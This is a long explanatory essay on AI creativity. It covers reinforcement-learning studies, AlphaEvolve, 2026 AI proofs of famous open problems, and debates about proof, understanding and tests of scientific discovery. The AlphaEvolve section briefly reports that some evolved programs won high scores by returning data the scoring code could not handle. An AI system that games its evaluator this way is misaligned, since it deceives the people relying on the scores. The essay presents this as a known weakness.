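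| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary training (Chen and colleagues) | AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (256) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, modified training (Chen and colleagues) | AIME 2025 | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% (256) |
| ProRL (Wu and colleagues) | Leg-counting puzzles | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (1,024) |
| OLMo-2-1B (Bangera and Gupta) | Grade-school problems | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (256) |

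AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a change of ten percentage points there is three problems.

Cai and colleagues got larger gains by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they gave the model the teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the new patterns came from the teacher, so this is closer to distillation than to the model discovering them itself.

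Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the improvement from training to a small share of the tokens a model writes. Training had raised Qwen3-4B's first-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. The base model could evidently carry out nearly all the steps, but it would not have made some of the decisions that mattered.

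Whether training adds anything may depend on what the base model already knows. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes three situations:

- The base model sometimes produces a full solution. Training makes this more reliable.
- It can do each step but rarely puts the steps together. Training can teach it the combination if a complete solution turns up at least occasionally.
- It cannot do one of the steps. It needs other training first.

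There is good evidence that models can learn combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 40% on chains of three linked problems after ordinary training, and 69% after training on chains of two. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found a limit in *Select and Improve*, where copies of a small model learned when to use each of two strategies for an unfamiliar form of arithmetic, but none invented a strategy. They gave some copies only a forward strategy, which works through the operations in order, and others only a backward one, which undoes them from the result. On harder problems, these copies levelled off at 50% to 60%, while copies that had seen both strategies reached at least 95%.

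Joining known steps in an untried way is a modest form of Boden's combinational creativity, so training can add something new. But these tests all use problems that other people posed and that have known answers, so they can't show whether a model has learned to ask better questions. They also use much smaller models than the leading companies train, so they are weak evidence about what the strongest models can learn.

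### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning also tends to narrow the range of solutions a model tries. Suppose a base model finds one correct solution to a problem in 10% of its attempts and a different one in 1%. In a group of eight attempts, the common solution appears at least once 57% of the time and the rare one 8% of the time. Training therefore reinforces the common solution far more often, which may eventually crowd out the rare one. The reward doesn't prevent this, because a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as high as one that gives ten different correct answers. If creative work depends on producing varied candidates and selecting among them, as the theory of blind variation holds, this narrowing makes a model worse at it.

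Other stages of training also make a model's answers less varied, and in the most detailed study they had a larger effect than reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from every stage of training. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two main finished models kept only 38% and 34% of the base model's variety, while versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%. The largest single loss, 62%, came when developers fine-tuned one version on reasoning from just two teacher models.

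Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. Only 38% of the loss was among correct answers on a programming test, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. Story writing shows the trade-off between variety and quality more clearly. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

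### Searching with a varied population

Keeping variety outside the model can counter the narrowing. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, does this by evolving a population of programs, much as the cap set search did. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to stop the programs from all becoming alike. The system can evolve separate populations on "islands", or it can keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one. An unusual program can then survive long enough for later versions to improve on it.

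*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) records that AlphaEvolve has improved data-centre scheduling, circuit designs and code for multiplying matrices. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that it also found new mathematical constructions. In that work, it often evolved programs that search for a construction instead of evolving the construction itself, so it produced new methods as well as new answers. It did this without retraining the language model, which suggests that existing models can discover more than they do in their first attempts.

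People still supply the problem, the starting program and the evaluator that scores the programs. The evaluator also has to be hard to exploit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes that some evolved programs got high scores by returning a type of data that the scoring code wasn't built to handle. So AlphaEvolve reaches only the second rung of the ladder, finding new methods for problems that people choose.

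### Rewarding novelty and learning taste

Developers can also reward variety directly. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) lists methods that add a bonus for answers the model gives a low probability, that differ in meaning from its other answers, or that share few words with them. These bonuses aim to keep answers to set problems varied, which is much easier than finding a question worth asking. They can also reward the wrong thing. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing test, one model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a bonus for unusual wording would have rewarded stories that were becoming more alike. Even real differences may have no value, and *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) warns that a distinct solution can pass its test and still be risky or costly. The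 recovery in Chen and colleagues' experiments came from choosing which problems to practise, without any bonus for novelty.

Training a model in research taste addresses value more directly. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and period, and trained models to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised their best model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which came out after its training data ended.

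They then used the judge to train a second model. This model proposed several follow-up ideas to a paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Evaluators rated the resulting ideas as likely to have more impact than those from the untrained model, but they judged only proposals, not completed research. In one example, the model read the abstract of *The Invisible Leash?* and suggested rewarding promising solutions that the base model considers unlikely. The suggestion is sensible, but other researchers had already proposed diversity rewards based on likelihood in 2025.

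Citations measure popularity as well as quality. Predicting which of two published papers did better is also easier than finding a rare good idea among thousands of bad ones. If only 0.1% of proposals were good, a judge that was right about 83% of both good and bad proposals would accept about 200 proposals for every good one it found.

### A gap of principle or of feedback?

Despite these experiments, language models may still be able to create in principle, since they give some probability even to texts that nobody has written. The difficulty is finding a new theory among those texts and recognising its value.

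This makes the gap seem to come mainly from missing feedback, which developers are trying to supply. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers invested in graders that assess solutions in more detail than a pass or fail, and the larger model had a $2.6 million reinforcement learning run. Such graders may work well where experts already agree on what good work looks like. A new framework is harder to grade because it can change what experts count as good work, and a grader trained on their past judgments may reject it.

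## What do AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics and physics show?

In 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. People had posed all of these problems, most of them decades ago, so the results are strong evidence that AI can solve problems but much weaker evidence that it can create. They are still relevant to creating because a hard enough problem may need a new method, and inventing a method is a step between finding answers and posing questions.

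| Result (2026) | Who posed the problem | Who chose the approach | New object or method | What checked it | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture is false (May) | Paul Erdős, 1946 | The model | Arrangements of points from richer number systems | Mathematicians who read the proof | General-purpose OpenAI model |
| Navier–Stokes flow can break down under an outside force (September) | Clay Mathematics Institute, 2000 | Disputed | A flow that breaks down | Lean, though the written proof differs | OpenAI model |
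| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (October) | Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, 1999 | The models | A faster algorithm for 3-SAT | Lean | Internal models at OpenAI and, separately, Anthropic |
| 50 physics calculations, 49 right (October) | The physicists who wrote the test | The model | None needed | Known answers | GPT-6 Astra |
| Navier–Stokes flow can break down without a force (November) | Jean Leray, 1934 | Two mathematicians, by an expected route | A flow that breaks down | Lean | AI tools under the mathematicians' direction |
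| Riemann hypothesis is true (November) | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | A mathematician, then increasingly Claude | Long chains of "theta lifts" | Lean and several independent checkers | Internal Claude model |
| Some operators have no invariant subspace (December) | Mid-twentieth-century analysts | The model | An operator of this kind | Anthropic's researchers and proof checkers | Internal Claude model |

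Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The systems are generalists, as far as their makers have described them. Unlike AlphaFold, which is a specialist, Claude and GPT-6 Astra also write software and draft letters.

### The unit distance conjecture

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives nearly 2*n* pairs, because each point inside it has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In a large grid of whole-number points, each point well inside has eight others at distance √5, 16 at √65 and 32 at √1105. Shrinking the grid until the distance √1105 becomes 1 therefore gives nearly 16*n* pairs. With suitable larger distances for larger grids, the total grows slightly faster than *n*, but more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above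 zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

In May an OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong by constructing arrangements with more than *n*^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero and infinitely many *n*. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with numbers from larger systems, in which far more differences have length 1. Number theorists had long studied these systems for other reasons.

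This is the counterexample that Arul Shankar praised for its original ideas and Thomas Bloom considered a natural generalisation of an old construction. Both descriptions fit, since keeping Erdős's method and changing the number system looks natural in hindsight, but nobody had made it work in 80 years, perhaps because anyone who believed the conjecture had little reason to try. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* quotes a similar judgement from the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, who observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" but thought that no human should get credit for the solution.

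### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is a logic puzzle made up of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* possible choices, or about 10^30 when *n* is 100. Computer scientists had found algorithms that need fewer than 2^*n* steps, but the number of steps still grew like 2^(δ*n*) for some fixed δ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no algorithm could bring δ below some fixed value greater than zero.

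On 26 October OpenAI released an algorithm that gets below every such δ, with a Lean proof. Its running time is 2^o(*n*), meaning the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. This can still be hopelessly slow. For example, an exponent of *n*/log₂*n* would qualify, and a puzzle with 1,000 variables would then take about 2^100 steps. Proving that P equals NP would require a much faster algorithm, and whether they are equal remains open.

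Anthropic published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results relied on the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, and they no longer show this.

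The algorithm is clearly a new method, and people did not suggest it. But its target was already well defined, because the hypothesis states exactly what an algorithm would have to do to refute it. The refutation also raises questions that nobody had much reason to ask before, such as which of the hardness results still hold, and so far mainly people are asking them.

Much of OpenAI's other work in mathematics followed the same pattern. The company announced ten results on 1 August and hundreds more on 6 October, all credited to "OpenAI" with no human authors. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, counts 377 results in the October announcement, most of them from a single prompt. For those, people supplied the problem and the model did the rest.

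Announced successes do not show how often a model fails. *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, repeats a rumour that OpenAI tried about 500 problems to get its ten August results. If the rumour is true, the success rate was about 2%. That would not make the ten proofs less correct, but it would be misleading to say that the model could solve open problems on demand.

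The First Proof project offers better evidence about reliability, because it fixes the problems in advance. Its second batch had ten research problems whose solutions the contributors knew but had never posted online. Experts refereed the answers from four AI systems built on models publicly available in May. The Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an acceptable solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

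### Who solved Navier–Stokes?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite within a finite time. The Euler equations describe the simpler case of a fluid without friction, and they raise the same question. Accounts of who solved the problem differ partly because several results appeared within three months:

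- On 7 September Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, released a proof that the Euler equations can blow up when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.
- On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, also with an outside force. The official statement of the Millennium Prize problem allows such a force.
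- On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of blowup for Navier–Stokes without any force. With Matei Coiculescu, they had also written a readable proof for Euler without a force.

The idea behind the first result came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao (2026) explains, one begins with a flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple has almost no effect on the larger flow until it takes over. Then one adds a still finer ripple and repeats the process. If each stage took half as long as the one before, for instance, infinitely many stages would fit into a finite time. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make this work only with a somewhat rough outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI to make it work with a smooth one. Buckmaster has said that no language model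 proposed the programme.

Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that human mathematicians also anticipated the route to the November result. The route is to use a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. AI did much of the work in both cases, but people chose the direction. These proofs are therefore good evidence that AI can carry out a very difficult plan, but little evidence about whether it could have devised one.

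OpenAI's result is harder to classify. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe how the announcement started a debate over how much people and machines each contributed, and quote Buckmaster comparing the moment to Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue. It is also unclear which argument deserves study. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof that came with it, so a mathematician who works through the paper is reading a different argument from the one the computer checked.

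### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. A smooth formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much larger than √*x*. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula gives 38,263 too many, which is well under a million, the square root of a trillion.

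Alpöge released a proof made with Claude on 20 November. It also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis. The release contained about 17 million lines of Lean but no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for an easier relative of the hypothesis, which concerns equations over finite number systems. Stepanov's method shows that an equation cannot have too many solutions:

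1. Build a function, much like a polynomial, that equals zero at every solution.
2. Arrange for each of these zeros to have a high multiplicity *m*, in the way that (*x* − 2)³ has a triple zero at 2.
3. A function of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting each as many times as its multiplicity. The equation therefore has at most *D*/*m* solutions.

If *D* is 1,000 and *m* is 10, there are at most 100 solutions. The method had no obvious counterpart for the primes because multiplicity depends on derivatives. A zero is triple when the function and its first two derivatives all vanish there, and it is not clear what it would mean to differentiate a whole number.

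Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts as a substitute. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Each lift imitates some of the effect of multiplicity, so they linked many together. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, or 1,000 lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

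Alpöge contributed much more than the question. By his account, he recognised a weak form of Stepanov's method, one without multiplicity, in an argument that OpenAI had published, and steered Claude towards a setting where a stronger form might work. Claude then "far outpaced" him in parts of number theory that he had not mastered, according to the announcement quoted in Quanta Magazine. The column says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Humans therefore contributed most to the most famous result, at least among the proofs credited mainly to AI. This may mean that the problem was too hard for a model to solve from one prompt, or only that Alpöge solved it with Claude before a model could solve it that way.

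Confidence in the proof rests on the Lean code rather than on this sketch, which one expert told Quanta "reads like it was written by an insane person". *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes what volunteers confirmed within a day. Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland's log, kept at MIT in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), shows that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, whereas a hidden assumption would have appeared as an additional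 axiom.

An earlier result shows that a model can also produce something its user did not ask for. In August an unreleased Claude model failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but proved something new about a related problem. Anthropic described this as an unintended by-product of the original request. Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called it AI's first major advance on the distribution of the primes. Nobody had asked for the result in that form, so it meets the definition of creating in a modest way, though humans still chose the subject and the goal.

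### A five-page counterexample, and physics

In the invariant subspace problem, an operator turns each vector in a space into another, and an invariant subspace is a collection of vectors that the operator keeps within that collection. For example, rotating ordinary space about a vertical axis leaves vectors along the axis where they are and keeps horizontal vectors horizontal, so the axis and the horizontal plane are both invariant subspaces. The problem was whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the standard setting for quantum mechanics, has a closed invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones (the zero vector alone and the whole space). Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without one in the 1970s and 1980s, but on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space.

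On 2 December Anthropic posted a proof that the answer for Hilbert space is also no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a post that month on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reported that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The paper is five pages long and bears Claude's name. AI proofs of famous problems therefore need not be enormous, and specialists can read this one to see how much of it is new. It is too early to tell whether the operator will change how mathematicians think about the subject, as Weierstrass's curve without a slope did.

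In physics the strongest results also answer existing questions. One of OpenAI's results of 26 October was a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. In November a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it depends on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The other half of this Millennium Prize problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

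Chandra and colleagues tested more routine research in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), a set of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. Several of its correct answers looked wrong at first only because the human solutions contained errors.

Physicists had already defined each calculation, so the score measures only the ability to solve problems. With only 50 questions, the true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%.

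### Is a proof that nobody understands a proof?

Before most of these results appeared, Tao argued that producing a proof is only the beginning of what mathematicians want from solving a problem. He described five stages:

1. Someone generates a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Referees and other specialists digest and accept it.
5. The result enters the standard theory of the field, in its natural generality and with the best available proof.

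These stages used to go together, because a person who found a proof generally understood it and could explain it to others. AI has made the first two much faster, so proofs can accumulate before anyone has digested them. Tao considers the last stage the most valuable and the least suited to automation. He also warns that AI can make a proof too smooth. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave signs of it, such as an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. A polished AI text may present hard and routine steps as though they were equally easy.

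Mathematicians valued the Navier–Stokes problem largely for the methods they hoped to develop while trying to solve it. A proof of blowup would hardly change weather forecasting, since simulations of fluids already work well. On 3 September, days before the first announcements, Tao (2026) worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede take a stricter view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proofs have a special role in mathematics because people can understand and share them. Anyone with enough training can follow the reasoning and see why a theorem is true, instead of taking someone's word for it. A formal proof can establish that a theorem is true without giving anyone this understanding. On their account, a proof should be intelligible, shareable and insightful, and the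 AI proofs have not met this standard.

Tao's rule is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if a computer had verified it. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand.

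In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), Calegari answers Conrad by asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He thinks that finding a proof and understanding it have become separate achievements. He compares Alpöge to someone who searches a library of every possible book and finds one containing the proof, which everyone can now try to read. In a later note, he accepts that this comparison made Alpöge sound too passive and admits that he does not know how to judge the achievement.

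A reader of Calegari's post offers the classification of finite simple groups as a precedent. Mathematicians accept this theorem although, the reader says, nobody understands the whole proof. This counts against the claim that one person must understand everything. But specialists understood the parts of the classification they wrote, whereas nobody had understood large parts of the Riemann proof when Alpöge released it.

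Some of the disagreement is about the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs can establish certainty, and Calegari agrees with them that the work of understanding still has to be done. On either view, a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show that it is true. The point about understanding matters more for judging creativity, because someone has to understand a proof before anyone can say how original its ideas are.

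People are quickly coming to understand the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what happened in the ten days after the release. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17 million lines to about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein directed several AI models in writing a 265-page explanation, and Jimmie Adriazola produced a 73-page account that marks the steps taken on trust. The company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. This work suggests that the proof contains ideas people can extract and reuse, and that AI can help extract them. It is also evidence against a sharp division in which machines generate proofs and people make sense of them.

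*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* objects that Tao's stages begin only once there is a claim to prove, so they leave out how mathematicians arrive at the claim. The paper suggests that proof became so important because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale, rather than because it was the main thing of value. If so, a machine that excels at proving has mastered the part of mathematics that was easiest to check.

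### How original are the proofs?

Many people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need a deep new insight. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao said in March that such a problem would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. In October, five weeks before the proof appeared, Tao still thought the problem was beyond current AI and guessed that people and AI together might make progress around 2050.

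Tony Zador, who is not a mathematician, used Claude to map how five Lean proofs draw on 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps connect different fields. Zador concludes that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as anyone can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through possible chess moves. The map is rough because it sorts the steps automatically by file and result names. But it agrees with Tao's first impression that the proof draws on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, which connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

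A proof that connects many fields can still be original. It could be the second of Tao's two possibilities, in which case his forecast was wrong about the date but not about what a solution would take. In Boden's terms this would be combinational creativity of a very high order. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) suggests a different comparison, with Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional players found the move bizarre before they saw how good it was. This comparison suggests something closer to invention than Deep Blue's search by sheer computing power. But AlphaGo did not change the rules of Go, so even Move 37 was exploratory rather than transformational.

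Stronger evidence of conceptual originality may be coming. On 7 December Alpöge announced proofs of a long list of major problems in number theory, and wrote that the key was finding "the right definition". A definition that made so many old problems tractable would be a new concept, on the third rung of the ladder. Woit (2026, *The Singularity*) looked for the definition but could not find it in any readable form. It is also unclear from Alpöge's wording whether he or Claude found it.

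## How well does AI come up with its own questions, ideas and experiments?

Asking AI for its own research ideas, conjectures and experiments tests its ability to create more directly than any proof does. AI does well when the product is small or when experts judge only a written proposal. It does much worse at open-ended research, and no AI system has yet changed the framework of a science.

### Good students and revolutionaries

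Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* that AI was on course to produce obedient students rather than great scientists. He was replying to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had predicted that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years.

Wolf had always been a top student, able to guess what the examiners would ask. As a doctoral student he found he was a mediocre researcher, unable to invent much that was not already in a book. He concluded that great scientists are more than very good students, because they ask questions nobody else has thought of and doubt what they have learned. He thought language models mostly do "manifold filling", meaning they fill the gaps between things people already know. Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun, which contradicted nearly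 everything he had learned, the equivalent of a model's training data.

Wolf's modern example, CRISPR, is weaker. He says Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed editing genes with a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. But biologists had found only the odd DNA repeats in the 1980s, and did not show that they belonged to an immune system until 2007, five years before Doudna and Charpentier published their method. Their work looks more like a quick application of a recent discovery than a challenge to a settled belief, and a well-read machine might manage that kind of application.

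Part of Wolf's claim, that models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, is now out of date. The unit distance counterexample of May 2026 used number theory to settle a question in plane geometry. According to a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* feature (Zhang, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*), the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the counterexample a real conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions. He adds that the model was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

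The proofs of 2026 don't contradict the rest of Wolf's claim, because he was confident that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' and said that this would not be a paradigm shift. He took the same view of AlphaGo's Move 37, which he called a straight-A student's answer to a question posed by the rules of Go. In his view, an Einstein-level achievement would be more like inventing Go.

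### Could a model from 1911 find relativity?

Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it could not know about, to see whether it began to ask the right questions. Demis Hassabis proposed a historical version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (Cheng, 2026) describes a variant in which the training data stops at 1901 and the model has to come up with Einstein's papers of 1905, including special relativity. Hassabis regards this as a test for AGI. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years.

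Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, bases his argument on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. Peirce illustrated them with a bag of beans:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. All the beans in the bag are white and these beans came from the bag, so these beans are white.
- Induction infers the rule from cases. Every bean so far from the bag has been white, so they are probably all white.
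- Abduction guesses an explanation. These beans are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Zahavy thinks that AI has mastered induction and is rapidly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. He argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced general relativity. There was too little data for induction to generalise from. The drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory left unexplained was only 43 arcseconds, about a hundredth of a degree, per century. Deduction needs axioms to start from, and Einstein had to find those first. Zahavy thinks a model could work out the consequences of Einstein's axioms but could not make the jump to them. He suggests that models able to simulate the physical world consistently might do better.

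Einstein's task was harder than the one in Peirce's example of abduction, where the reasoner already knows the rule about the bag. Einstein had to invent the rule as well. Franceschelli and Musolesi call this creative abduction and connect it with Boden's transformational creativity.

A few developers have tried something like Hassabis's test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Zhang reports that the model once proposed light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena. Hla had also given it the lift thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity,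 which is more help than Hassabis's test allows.

These failures are poor evidence about the leading models, because historical models are weak at everything. *Introducing talkie* describes one of the larger ones, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Meta trained Llama 3, an open model from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model that could follow Einstein's mathematics, let alone originate it.

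Later knowledge also leaks in through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Nick Levine and his colleagues found that their 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two checks for leaks, based on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. One measures how improbable a description of each event is according to the model, and this improbability should rise for events after the cutoff date. The other tests whether the model can recall the event. This check works only if the model can recall events from before its cutoff, because a model that recalls almost nothing will look free of leaks.

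Another approach is to disguise historical examples. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-parameter model could at least recognise a conceptual change. Einstein and Hendrik Lorentz, for example, used the same equations, but Lorentz explained them by motion through an aether and Einstein by a new account of space and time. The model had to pick the reinterpretation from two candidates, so guessing would be right half the time. In some trials, the researchers replaced all the names with meaningless ones.

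| Episode | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust dimming distant supernovae | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model could still solve the relativity episode in disguise because relativity's characteristic factor, (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2), is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. On the other four episodes, it gave only 17 right answers in 48 trials of the disguised version with statistics. This suggests that the model relied on remembering the history. However, it also scored 83% on the invented episodes, which it could not have read about, when the names were intact. Meaningful names evidently help a model reason as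 well as remember, so part of the drop may be unrelated to memory. The study also used only five episodes and a model far smaller than the leading ones.

Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would arrive at the law of gravitation. According to Zhang, it produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. A model can therefore learn a lot about orbits without finding the one principle that explains them. But this was a specialist model trained on orbits, and a generalist that can run experiments and propose equations might do better.

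Simulated worlds with invented laws can also avoid the leakage problem. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends hiding simple laws in artificial worlds and testing whether AI can find them. This is partly a reply to the objection that people may not find another general relativity either, if physics has run out of simple, testable theories. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) takes up the idea and grades four steps of discovery separately. It draws on the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, who valued "consilience", a theory's success in explaining facts of a different kind from those that suggested it.

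Even when a test uses an invented world, its designer knows what there is to find. Franceschelli and Musolesi consider a test in which a model sees examples in *n* dimensions and has to extend them to *n* + 1, as someone might go from circles to spheres. Designing such tasks for new fields would itself take transformational creativity, so they suspect that a general test may be impossible. They expect the best evidence to come from an agent that does something like inventing a new geometry or a new style of art when no one has set up a test for it.

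### Rating ideas, then trying them

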